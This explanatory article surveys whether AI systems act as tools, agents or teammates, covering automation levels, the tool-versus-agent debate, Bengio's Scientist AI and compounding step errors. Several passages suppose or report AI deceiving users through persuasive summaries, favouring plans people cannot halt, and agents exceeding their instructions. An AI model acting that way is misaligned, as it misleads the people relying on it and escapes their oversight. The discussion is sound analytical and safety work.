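# AI as tool, agent or teammate: what the arguments, experiments and incidents show

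## What it means to call an AI system a tool, an agent or a teammate

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can work as a tool that a person uses, an agent that acts on a person's behalf, or a member of a team that includes people. Engineers and psychologists were arguing over these roles by the 1960s. The argument has mattered more since about 2023, when many developers began connecting language models to other software and letting them carry out whole tasks. It is harder because researchers have no agreed definition of an AI agent. People have used the term for voice assistants such as Siri and for programs that write and test software for hours unattended.

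### One journey, three systems

A *tool* is a system that works only as a step in a person's action, where the person chooses the goal and carries out or approves the result. For example, when a driver has to cross a city, the route planner on her phone collects traffic reports, compares routes and shows her the quickest three. She picks one or ignores them all, and she does the driving.

Suppose instead that she names the destination and the car drives itself. It changes lanes, brakes for a cyclist and leaves the main road when its data show a queue ahead, and nobody approves any of these moves. The car is then an *agent*, a system that chooses and carries out its own sequence of actions towards a goal, without approval of each step. "Chooses" here means only that the software selects among options, not that it has wishes or awareness.

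A third car also drives, but it works out the route with her. It proposes the motorway, and she tells it she has a parcel to collect on the other side of town. It shows her that the battery will not cover the detour, so they choose a route with a charging stop. They have also agreed who takes the wheel in roadworks. This is *human-AI teaming*, which means designing a shared task so that people and AI systems depend on each other, with roles, communication and authority settled between them.

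*Automation* means transferring a function from a person to a machine. *Autonomy* is how much a system may do, and for how long, without a person's decision. The two don't always go together. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review concerned mainly with military operations, gives the example of space hardware that shuts itself down when it detects a fault. The hardware has high autonomy for that one protective act, while a person who may act only on orders has low autonomy, however capable they are. The review therefore attaches two questions to any claim of autonomy: from whom, and to do what? A self-driving car, for example, has autonomy from its passenger in steering but not in choosing the destination.

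An AI system needs more than a friendly voice to be a "teammate". Research on human teams defines a team by common goals, assigned roles and interdependence, and the National Academies committee keeps that definition. A soldier may rely heavily on a map or a helmet, but neither is a team member. Several people who report separately to an officer and receive separate orders are not a team either. To belong to a team, an AI system must be capable of interdependence and have some autonomy in carrying out its part. A chatty route planner is not a teammate because it lacks both.

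The committee argues that teammates need not match one another in ability, responsibility or authority. It cites the rescue work after a block of flats collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, where people worked alongside search dogs and drones. Most of the literature it reviews calls for a human to be in charge. The three terms therefore don't rank systems by autonomy, with "teammate" at the top. The car that negotiates the route has less autonomy than the car that simply drives, because it needs the driver's agreement.

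### How a present-day AI agent works

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever text it receives. The model produces only text, and ordinary software around it, called a harness or scaffold, turns that text into action.

An agent might be instructed to get a delivery van to a hospital by ten o'clock. The harness assembles a document containing the instruction, the van's position and a list of the software the agent can use, which includes a map service, a traffic feed and a program that sends directions to the van. The model receives the document and produces a short structured request, such as a query to the map service for routes to the hospital. The harness recognises the request, checks that the agent has permission to make it, runs the query and adds the answer to the document.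 The model then receives the longer document and requests traffic data for the two shortest routes. The feed shows a closed bridge on one of them, so the model's next request sends the van along the other. The cycle repeats until the model reports that the task is finished or the harness reaches a limit on time or cost.

Machines were already running loops in the late 1970s, when a laboratory at MIT was developing a remotely controlled arm that could take a nut off a bolt. The arm gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled. If the force on the arm exceeded a set value, the nut was still on, and the arm turned it again. An operator had to foresee that this might happen and write the test for it. In the van's case, nobody wrote a rule about closed bridges. An agent that can act without such a rule is useful on errands that no programmer has thought through, but nobody can list beforehand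 everything it might do.

"Tool" and "agent" describe an arrangement of model, harness, permissions and people, so a user can't tell from a model's name alone which of the two they are using. The same model that runs in the van's loop can also sit behind a chat window, where a person asks for the quickest way to the hospital, reads the reply and decides whether to follow it. There the model is working as a tool. A developer can also set the harness to stop before every action and wait for a person's approval. By the definition above, that turns the agent back into a tool, though only on paper if the person clicks "approve" two hundred times a day without reading.

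Moving from one arrangement to the other now takes little work. In 2023, OpenAI gave developers a built-in way to have its models produce structured requests, and in late 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting models to outside software.

### The computer as partner and the computer as instrument

One of the two main design traditions began as a complaint about rigid programs. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) observed that a programmer had to foresee every alternative, and that the process stopped when something unforeseen came up. He imagined a commander who formulates a problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer and receives a twenty-foot sheet of numbers next week, after the battle is over. Licklider wanted people to be able to think with a computer as they would with "a colleague whose competence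 supplements your own".

Licklider's evidence was a study of himself. In 1957 he tracked what he did in the hours he regarded as work, and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours on calculations to make six sets of experimental results comparable, then needed only a few seconds to see what they meant. He admitted that the sample was inadequate, but used it to decide which work to hand over. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while the machine would calculate, plot and simulate. He did not expect the partnership to last for ever, conceding that machines alone might one day do most of the thinking. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would do little of military significance before 1980. That left perhaps fifteen years in which to use the partnership,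 though he said the figure might be ten or 500.

Douglas Engelbart's *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) treats the computer as a way to extend a person's abilities. In its opening example, an architect uses a computer screen to design a building on a steep hillside. The architect enters an excavation, a slab floor and concrete walls, views the result from the road above, and asks whether glare from the windows could blind a driver. The computer works out that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect makes every design decision. Engelbart listed four means by which people extend their abilities: artifacts (including computers), language, working methods, and the training that makes the other three effective. He wanted to improve the trained person together with all of these, so a better machine without a change in working methods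 would have achieved only part of his aim.

Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, a single-author preprint, traces today's "teammate" to Licklider and today's "tool" to Engelbart. This is roughly right, but Tong also calls Licklider's partnership co-equal, which Licklider's text does not support. Licklider gives the computer "a clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and in recognising what is relevant. Engelbart, although Tong links him to the tool, named his instrument the "clerk", after an office worker. The two men differed more sharply in what they wanted to improve. Licklider focused on the coupling between two unlike parties, while Engelbart focused on the equipped and trained person.

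### Levels and stages of automation

Neither man offered a way to measure how much of a task a machine had taken over. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, supplied a ten-level scale. The journey across the city can illustrate the levels, in the form that later authors usually give. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it lists all the routes, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it recommends one. At level 5 the car takes the recommended route if the driver approves. At level 6 it announces the route and takes it unless she objects within a set time. At level 7 it takes the route and then informs her. At level 8 it informs her only if she asks, and at level 9 only if its program determines that she should be told. At level 10 it decides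 everything and takes no account of her. The line between tool and agent, as defined above, falls between levels 5 and 6, because from level 6 the car can act without the driver's explicit approval.

A single number hides a good deal, because a machine may do nearly all of one part of a task and nothing of another. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting) and gave each stage its own level. The three systems then look like this:

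| Stage | Route planner | Car that drives itself | Car that negotiates the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Planner collects traffic reports | Car uses sensors and traffic reports | Car uses sensors; driver adds what she knows |
| Analysing it | Planner estimates journey times | Car predicts how traffic will move | Car estimates times and battery use; driver corrects it |
| Deciding | Driver picks the route | Driver names the destination; car picks the rest | Driver and car settle the route; car picks the manoeuvres |
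| Acting | Driver steers | Car steers | Car steers; driver takes over in roadworks |

The planner collects and analyses its data without human approval, so at those two stages it is almost fully automated and, in that respect, agent-like. It counts as a tool overall because the driver decides and acts, though she chooses only among the three routes that the planner's analysis left on the screen. *How does navigation system behavior influence human behavior?* adapts the 2000 scale to such navigation systems. Its version runs from the human deciding and acting to the system doing both.

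The level of automation can also change during use. The US Air Force has fitted fighter aircraft with a system that takes over the controls only when a crash into the ground is imminent. The National Academies committee reports that it has saved several lives but may also encourage complacency. Engineers call automation "adaptive" when the system sets the level and "adaptable" when the person does. They also distinguish trading control, in which the driver hands over the wheel completely and later takes it back, from sharing control, in which the driver and the car steer at the same time. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) links the debate over which suits road traffic better to the known pitfalls of automation.

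Some researchers object that the scales lack scientific grounding and treat people and machines as interchangeable parts. The National Academies committee reports the reply of two human-factors researchers, David Kaber and Mica Endsley, that the levels give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning, that they need not stay fixed, and that a designer has to decide who does what in any case. Jamieson and Skraaning, in a response to Kaber, agree with him that models built on human information processing may fail to describe what operators of complex systems do. This objection counts against using the scales to predict human performance, but much less against using them to describe who does which part of a task.

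### Three questions, and what hangs on them

The recent success of AI agents may come from fewer errors, more general capability, or both. A loop may run for hundreds of steps, and one wrong step early on can spoil the rest. A fall in the *step error rate*, the chance that a system gets one step of a task wrong, might therefore be enough to explain why agents now finish much longer tasks. *General capability* is an ability that carries over to many kinds of task, including kinds nobody built or trained the system to do. The implications for a designer depend on which explains more of the progress. If it is mostly fewer errors on familiar steps, a firm that has tested its agent on deliveries knows little about how it would handle an evacuation. An agent that has improved mostly through general capability may well manage the evacuation, and may also complete deliveries by means that nobody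 thought to forbid.

People also disagree about how far AI systems can still be treated as tools, as the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky proposed for advanced AI in 2012. The answer affects how people supervise them. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) described a growing class of jobs that gave operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Later research summarised by the National Academies committee suggests that people do such jobs poorly. The more reliable the automation, the less likely its overseers are to know what is happening when it fails and they have to take over. Blame also becomes harder to assign. A person who approves a result can fairly be held responsible for it, but when an agent acts without approval, responsibility might lie with the user who set the goal, the developer of the model, or the firm that fixed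 the agent's *authorised scope*, meaning the systems, data and actions it has permission to use.

Whether designing for human-AI teaming gives better results depends on what the team is compared with. Licklider and Engelbart both compared a person who has a computer with a person who has none, and the gain in that comparison is called *human augmentation*. They had little reason to ask whether the machine would do better without the person, because in 1960 it could do so little alone. With present systems, that is often the first thing to check. The stricter measure is *human-AI synergy*, which is the gain of a person with AI over the better of the two working alone. If a hospital's doctors improve with an AI system but still do worse than the system by itself, the hospital has augmentation without synergy. It then has to decide what the doctors are there to do, and whether they can fairly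 be blamed for a diagnosis they had little part in making.

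## Arguments about whether advanced AI can remain a tool

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, based a proposal for advanced AI on the idea that the same calculation could either inform a person or trigger an action. For example, a hospital could show a computer's diagnosis to a doctor or send the matching prescription straight to the pharmacy. Karnofsky was assessing the Singularity Institute, a charity that warned that a machine far more intelligent than people could wipe them out. The institute assumed that such a machine would act on the world to maximise some measure of value, so it studied how to make the measure safe. Karnofsky questioned whether the machine needed to act on the world at all.

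### Calculating and executing

Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed an early version of the idea by email. Karnofsky sent Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute, an outline of a short program. The program goes through all possible actions, predicts from a fixed body of data what each would lead to, scores the outcomes against the user's goal and keeps the best action. Its last line reports that action to the user. If that line executed the action instead, the program would be an agent.

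In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) distinguished tools from agents by what they do after calculating which action would maximise a parameter P, given a data set D. A tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the action, its likely intermediate effects and which other actions also score well. An agent carries out the action. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the user to decide whether to follow it. He thought it was a category error to describe such a program as "wanting" anything, and saw no reason to expect it to deceive its user.

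Karnofsky went further and argued that tool mode "ought to be our default picture" of general AI, meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's. Practically all existing software could run as a tool. Even Watson, the IBM system that answered questions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could list its candidate answers with their scores. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence itself consists of separable steps, in which a system considers some actions, scores them and only then executes one. If so, programmers who can find where scoring ends and execution begins can leave out the execution.

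Some people had already argued to Karnofsky that powerful AI would come from a program that rewrites its own code, and that such a program must be an agent. He replied that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and stop, leaving a better tool. Others pointed out that good predictions require data, and that collecting data is an action. Karnofsky's tool would work from a fixed data set. If more data would help, it would report what to collect and why, and people could review these proposals less closely in one domain at a time, once they had seen them work. He also considered the possibility that someone racing for power would build an agent regardless. He said such a person would be unlikely to apply the institute's safety theory either, so the remedy was security against reckless people.

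Of his three answers, the one about data sacrifices the most usefulness. A program that repairs software can run each attempted repair, read the test results and discard the failures. With D fixed, it has to propose an untested repair or wait for a person to run every test, which slows the work to that person's pace.

### What the user can check

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied the same year. *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a 2023 forum post, summarizes his reply as two main claims, that tool AI is not trivial to build and that it is not obvious people should or will build general AI this way.

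Yudkowsky argued that a tool AI for hard problems would be difficult to build. Even Google Maps doesn't examine every route, and a planner for harder problems also needs shortcuts, so its plan will depend on those shortcuts as well as on the goal. Counting the moves in a given solution to a Rubik's Cube is easy, but it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position in 20. In Yudkowsky's view, a planner that beats people at problems like this must be capable of original research. Karnofsky's outline of a tool AI reduces all of this work to one vague line, the prediction function, and the line that reports the result is almost as vague.

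Users may be unable to check what a tool AI reports. If a chess computer recommends a pawn move and the player asks why, the true answer is a tree of billions of positions. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure a cancer, biologists may be unable to confirm that the protein will fold as predicted, so approving the plan means trusting the system. The designers could require plans that people understand, but then the system must score the effect of its explanation on the user. If the score depends only on how good the outcome is, a false explanation that leads the user to the right action counts as a success. If it depends on whether the user's beliefs turn out true, the system can earn a perfect score by giving a patient a hopeless prognosis that comes true because the patient gives up treatment.

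Armstrong (2012) argued in *Tools versus agents* that a disastrous plan from a very intelligent system would look like a series of payments, emails and typed commands, with nothing labelled "kill everyone", so people would have to judge it by the system's own summary. He concluded that the criteria for a good summary would take the place of an agent's measure of value and be about as hard to get right. He also argued that a plan fails if people take fright and stop it halfway, so a tool that ranks plans by their chance of success will rank highest those that nobody wants to stop until it is too late. He considered a tool slightly safer than a free agent.

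One commenter objected that Armstrong had scored the report instead of the plan. A route planner ranks routes by how long they would take a driver who follows them, not displays by how likely the driver is to obey. As long as the designers keep those two scores separate, nothing in the program favours a seductive display. This reply is good, but it doesn't cover the language models people now use. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two main forces in the training of general-purpose AI: predicting how a text continues, and giving answers that human raters will like. Training for approval scores a report by its effect on a reader. That doesn't prove that any particular answer misleads, but it means that Karnofsky's confidence in Google Maps can't simply be extended to chatbots.

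Yudkowsky also claimed that Karnofsky had misread ordinary software. Computers reallocate memory, cars apply stability control, factory robots move parts and high-frequency trading programs make trades, all without a person approving each action. The programs people notice are the ones that offer them options. The examples undercut the idea that software *usually* runs as a tool. They don't settle whether it *could*, although stability control would be useless if it had to wait for the driver's consent.

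### The pressure to close the loop

Tallinn had identified a weakness that doesn't depend on deceptive summaries. Someone could connect even a harmless planner to a trivial "master" program that repeatedly asks it for the best next action and carries it out. His example was a program that asks which data packets to send to the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky conceded that the connection would probably be easy to make. But he wrote that Google Maps doesn't drive your car unless you hook the car up to it, which is "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Self-driving cars did prove hard to build, but many reasonable people were tempted to build them.

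Tallinn also foresaw that competing owners of such planners would try to cut the time their machines spent waiting for a human. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern develops this into a general economic argument about the pressure on people who build and buy AI systems. The argument rests on Amdahl's law, which limits how much one can speed up a process by improving only part of it. If a person takes up a fraction h of the total time, no improvement in the software can make the whole process more than 1/h times faster. For example, if an overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading algorithm's decisions, better software can at most double their speed.

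The person's share of the time also grows as the software gets faster. If a program takes nine minutes to draft a reply to a customer and an employee takes one minute to approve it, approval takes a tenth of the total time. If a better program drafts the reply in six seconds, approval takes about nine-tenths of the total, and the employer starts to question whether that step is worth paying for.

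Gwern's best example is "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the players, not all of them grandmasters, picked from moves that the program suggested. By Gwern's account, human mistakes, including mouse slips, increasingly decided games around 2007, and people now contribute mostly by preparing openings. Chess suits the argument well because its rules are fixed and its results are clear. In a job where people disagree about what counts as a good outcome, removing the person may take longer or may never be worthwhile.

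The essay also claims, more ambitiously, that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system learns better when it can choose what to do. Suppose a learner has to locate a boundary on a line to within one per cent. It needs on the order of 100 points if they are random, but only about seven if it chooses each one to halve the remaining interval. Similarly, a data set of random robot-arm movements would contain almost no successful grips to learn from, whereas a robot that tries its best guess and adjusts can improve. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, reached professional strength by predicting human moves and became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern also gives what he calls a trivial proof that, with enough data, the best agent can never be worse than the best tool, since an agent can always behave as a tool by taking no action except to report.

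Most of this evidence concerns training. AlphaGo learned by acting, but inside a simulated game, and its owners could afterwards have used it only to suggest moves to a human player. Gwern also counts a network's choice of which part of an image to process as a form of agency, but a route planner could make such choices without controlling a car. So a developer could let a system act while it learns and then sell it as a tool. This is not possible when the system can learn only from real patients or customers, or when the task itself consists of trying things and seeing what happens, as with the software repairs. The trivial proof compares peak performance and ignores the harm from mistakes, although an agent's extra options include harmful ones.

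By 2023, one commenter on the forum post had credited Karnofsky with roughly foreseeing the boom in generative AI, whose first products made text and images for people to use. But the commenter thought Gwern was winning the argument, because developers were turning these products into agents as fast as they could. Events since then support that judgement. The harness around a present-day agent is the kind of master program Tallinn described, and Bengio and colleagues say the leading AI companies are focused on building general agents.

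The arrival of agents therefore confirms that the loop is easy to add and that customers want it. It provides very little evidence about Karnofsky's main claim, that tools are safer, because people also buy dangerous products. As he predicted, a developer can still put a person between the model's request and the harness that executes it. The agents that arrived are also not the maximisers that the institute had in mind. Another commenter discussed an old thought experiment in which a machine told to fill a cauldron floods the room to be certain of success. The commenter argued that a robot built on a language model would probably just fill the cauldron, because models trained on human text interpret instructions with considerable common sense. Someone else replied that human text also contains plenty of deception to imitate, and agents have since exceeded their instructions in real incidents.

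### A test for agency

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test for agency based on how a system chooses its actions, whereas the arguments so far have distinguished tools from agents by who carries out the action. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions influenced the world in a different way. By this test, a firm that sets a price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

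In their worked example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares in a row. Cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. If it heads right, its chance of reaching the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it heads left, the chance is 0.30. If an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips with probability 0.75, heading right gives a chance of only 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30, and a mouse that has learned about the change will head left. This switch is evidence that the mouse's choice depends on its consequences. If the experimenter changes the ice for a single trial without warning, the mouse will still head right, but this is not evidence against its agency, because it had no chance to learn about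 the change.

A thermostat fails the test because it doesn't adapt when its actions have different effects. If someone replaces the heater with a cooling unit, the thermostat will keep switching the unit on as the room gets colder. Its designers would have wired it differently had they known about the swap, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, and the training process strengthens those that earn a reward. Training in a changed environment would produce a different policy, but a policy generally won't adapt once it is frozen.

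A chatbot could count as an agent under Kenton and colleagues' test, even though it runs on a frozen model and so at first seems to belong with the thermostat. They count people as agents because people usually adapt once they know that their actions have new consequences, and they note that it is easy to tell people about those consequences in ordinary language. A user can tell a chatbot too, for example by asking for some commands and mentioning that a machine will read the answer and execute every line. If the chatbot then leaves out its usual friendly explanation, it has changed its output because the output would have a different effect. A chatbot that did this reliably, across many kinds of consequence, would have a fair claim to pass the test, while one that wrote the same answer regardless would fail.

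The problem is clearer with a coding agent, which writes and runs software. Suppose a company swaps the agent's save and delete commands and tells it so in its initial instructions. If the agent switches commands before making a single mistake, it has adapted as the mouse did. Switching only in response to error messages is weaker evidence of adaptation, since a thermostat also responds to its surroundings by a fixed rule. A sceptic could even treat the entire mapping from instructions to commands as one fixed rule, in which case only the input has changed. Whether the agent counts as adapting therefore depends on where the person applying the test draws the boundary of the system, as it does for the thermostat.

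This criterion supplements the earlier one of acting without approval. If a person approves every command, the coding agent becomes a tool again by the earlier criterion, but it may choose commands just as adaptively as before. A system that only displays text could also count as an agent under the test in *Discovering Agents*, and this gives a way to investigate Armstrong's worry. An experimenter could change how users respond to a planner's reports, let the planner learn of the change, and see whether it then ranks plans differently, which a pure tool in Karnofsky's sense shouldn't do.

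### Designs meant to stay tools

K. Eric Drexler, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), argued that general AI could consist of many services, each of which does a bounded task with bounded resources and then stops, rather than a single machine with goals of its own. When people need a new service, services that develop software could build it. Gwern, who disagrees, summarises the economic side of the argument as a claim that narrow tool AI will win despite the benefits of agency.

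Running a translation service in a loop only produces more translation, but a planning service in a loop can hand out jobs to the other services until it reaches a goal. The whole collection then acts without approval, even though each part would count as a tool. Kenton and colleagues similarly observe that goal-directed behaviour in advanced reinforcement learning systems can emerge from components that are not themselves agents. So Drexler's design needs limits on whatever coordinates the services, such as a budget, a deadline or a person who approves each handover. Present-day agents resemble his scheme in that they call on many narrow pieces of software, but developers have put a general model in charge of the calls, which is closer to what Gwern expected.

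Bengio and colleagues want to remove agency from the powerful component itself. Their "Scientist AI", which is a research plan and not a working system, has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the observed data, and an inference machine uses the theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. In the standard Bayesian form, the probability of answer Y to question X, given data D, is

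P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(T | D) × P(Y | X, T),

where the sum runs over the theories T. Each theory contributes its own prediction, weighted by how probable the data make the theory. Suppose an engineer asks whether a dam will leak within a year after some odd sensor readings. A faulty sensor explains the readings with probability 0.8, and in that case the chance of a leak is 0.01. A crack explains them with probability 0.2, and then the chance is 0.5. The answer is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.108. A system that settled on the likelier theory would have answered 0.01, and the engineer might have gone home.

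The design also separates what is true from what people say. A language model learns how people would continue a text, including people who are lying or mistaken. The Scientist AI would treat "someone wrote that the dam is safe" as an observation, and the dam being safe as one possible cause.

Bengio and colleagues name three ingredients of agency: intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the ability to act on the world). A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be highly intelligent but has no affordances. They argue that dangerous agency requires all three, so their Scientist AI is designed to have intelligence but no goals and almost no affordances. Each question has one correct probability, given the theories and the data, so the system has no room to choose an answer for its effect on the reader. Its forecasts can still influence events, just as an election forecast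 may change votes or, as Gwern points out, route planners change the traffic they are predicting. To avoid this, Bengio and colleagues propose asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist or has no influence. A system built this way should not count as an agent under the test in *Discovering Agents*, because its answer should stay the same however people would react to it.

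This guarantee holds only for a system that has found the best possible solution to its training problem. Any real neural network will only approximate that solution, and Bengio and colleagues say that handling the resulting errors is an important part of their plan. They expect more computing power to bring their system closer to the right answers, but cite evidence that current systems become more prone to deception as training scales up. Their short-term version gives weaker assurance because it adapts an existing language model.

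Bengio and colleagues accept that even the full version of their system would become an agent if a user repeatedly asked it what to do to achieve some goal, did it, and reported back what happened. They propose to address this with technical guardrails, security around the system, and law. "Non-agentic by design" therefore describes a component, and the design protects against accidents more than against people who want an agent.

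One proposed use deliberately puts the Scientist AI inside a loop. Another system, possibly an unsafe agent, proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that it would cause various kinds of harm, and the combined system blocks it if the risk exceeds a limit set by people. Nobody approves the individual actions, so the combination is an agent with a built-in safety check, and it can run at the speed Gwern argues is necessary. The check's protection is limited by the list of harms it covers. The proposed use in scientific research is closer to Karnofsky's tool. The system would work out which experiment best distinguishes between competing theories, which recovers part of the advantage that Gwern attributes to agents, and scientists would decide whether to run it.

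### Calling AI a tool as description, forecast and policy

Those designs would take years of work, but Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI can stay under control without any technical breakthrough or drastic policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". They use "normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction and a prescription, each of which needs its own evidence. They say that they are stating a worldview and haven't tried to answer every counterargument.

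Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence for their prediction concerns the speed of change. New methods have to become products, and then people and organisations have to change their habits. Factories took nearly 40 years to gain much from electricity, because the gains came only after owners redesigned whole buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect even slower progress where mistakes are costly. One hospital system for predicting sepsis looked accurate in the developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because letting them learn from crashes would have been too dangerous.

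These are good reasons to expect agents to spread slowly through hospitals and courts, but weaker reasons to expect AI to remain a tool, because a technology can spread slowly and still act without approval wherever it is used. Critics of the essay similarly argue that slow adoption is better evidence about institutions than about the technology they adopt. They also doubt that companies will avoid poorly controlled systems just because the mistakes are expensive. A firm in a race may decide that the mistakes are worth it. Narayanan and Kapoor have also made narrower predictions, about forecasting and persuasion, which are easier to check than their worldview.

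Whether AI is a tool depends on how it is deployed, since the same model can be a tool in a chat window and an agent in an unsupervised loop. Some writers hold that running in a loop doesn't make a model an agent. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, reserves agency for beings that act with forethought and intention and can regulate and reflect on what they do, which she argues machines currently can't. She says AI isn't a teammate either, because collaboration requires parties of similar moral status. She also cites the philosophers Josiah Ober and John Tasioulas, who argue that developers should build AI systems as intelligent tools that help people flourish, not as proxies for human agency.

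Margaryan is arguing against the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who said on television that "AI is not a tool, it is an agent" because it can make decisions and invent new ideas by itself. They could both be right about the facts, because they use different standards. Software can select and execute a series of actions that nobody has approved, as Harari fears, without having intentions in Margaryan's sense. Her standard matters for blame. If a machine can't intend anything or reflect on it, it can't be guilty of anything, and responsibility has to rest with people. Her standard matters much less for supervision, because a machine without intentions can still be out of control, as a runaway lorry is.

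Her list is also harder to apply than it looks. Some AI systems already compare several courses of action before taking one, and a coding agent revises its work when a test fails. Margaryan would presumably answer that this only imitates forethought and self-regulation. *Discovering Agents* requires only that a system's choices would change if their consequences did. Experiments on behaviour can settle whether a given system will do something its user didn't foresee, but not which standard should define an "agent".

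Others accept that advanced systems will be agents but still call them tools, because they consider an obedient agent a tool of its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. They compare such a system to a conscientious civil servant, who uses judgement in applying the rules but doesn't replace them with personal opinions about what would be best. On this view, an AI system can have a great deal of autonomy and remain a tool, provided that people set its goals and it follows them faithfully. "Tool" here means a system that serves its principal's purposes, whether or not anyone approves its individual steps.

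That position is coherent, but it gives up the safeguard that made Karnofsky's tool attractive, human review of each plan before anything happens, and has to rely on faithful obedience instead. Bengio and colleagues doubt that anyone yet knows how to ensure such obedience. They compare instructions to laws, which a clever party can follow to the letter while defeating their purpose. Obedience also doesn't protect against a principal with bad aims. Karnofsky had admitted this about his own proposal in 2011, when he told Tallinn that a very powerful planner would be enormously dangerous because "it would help its user get whatever that user wanted".

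The prescriptive claim, that people *should* keep AI as a tool, can hold even if the other two fail. Its main difficulty, which Gwern identified, is that anyone who keeps a person in the loop is at a disadvantage against competitors who don't. Requiring approval for fewer decisions may be part of the answer. A delivery firm could let its agent reroute vans freely and require a dispatcher's consent only before the agent cancels a hospital's order or spends more than a set amount. If those decisions take up two per cent of the total time, then by Amdahl's law the firm can still speed up the whole operation as much as fiftyfold. Karnofsky suggested something similar, relaxing review in one domain at a time. This approach depends on the firm knowing beforehand which decisions are dangerous, which is harder when the agent can find routes nobody thought of.

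## How fewer errors per step can produce much longer tasks

A short calculation shows how much longer an agent's tasks could become through a fall in its step error rate alone.

### The compounding formula

Suppose a task has n steps and an agent gets each one right with probability p. Suppose also that the steps are independent, so that a mistake on one doesn't change the chance of a mistake on the next, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. It then completes the task only if every step is right. The chance of getting two steps right is p × p, and the chance of getting all n right is

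P(success) = pⁿ.

To find the longest task the agent completes with probability s, set pⁿ equal to s and take logarithms of both sides. This gives n × ln(p) = ln(s), so

n = ln(s) / ln(p).

For p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, n is −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps. Other values follow in the same way:

| Chance of getting a step right | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 2 |
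| 0.99 | 69 | 22 |
| 0.995 | 138 | 45 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 |

When errors are rare, ln(p) is almost exactly minus the step error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task a system can complete at a given success rate. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 would add less than one percentage point to the score on a test of single steps. On a job of 700 steps, it would raise the success rate from less than one in a thousand to about one in two. Someone who saw only the long jobs would probably conclude that the newer system had gained a new ability.

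*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to question whether shrinking gains on short tests mean that progress is slowing. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% doubles the 50% length from 69 steps to about 138, and raising it to 99.75% and then 99.875% doubles the length twice more. Each gain in accuracy is half the size of the one before, yet the length grows exponentially.

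Their assumptions resemble those of a 2023 talk by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" (autoregressive models produce text one piece at a time). The same formula can support pessimism or optimism, depending on p. An agent has about an even chance of completing seven steps when p is 0.9, and nearly 7,000 steps when p is 0.9999.

### Testing execution by itself

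Longer tasks usually require more planning and knowledge as well as more steps, so you can't tell from a failure alone which of these the model struggled with. Sinha and colleagues therefore supplied the plan and the knowledge themselves, so that they tested only *execution*, which means carrying out steps that someone else has chosen. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

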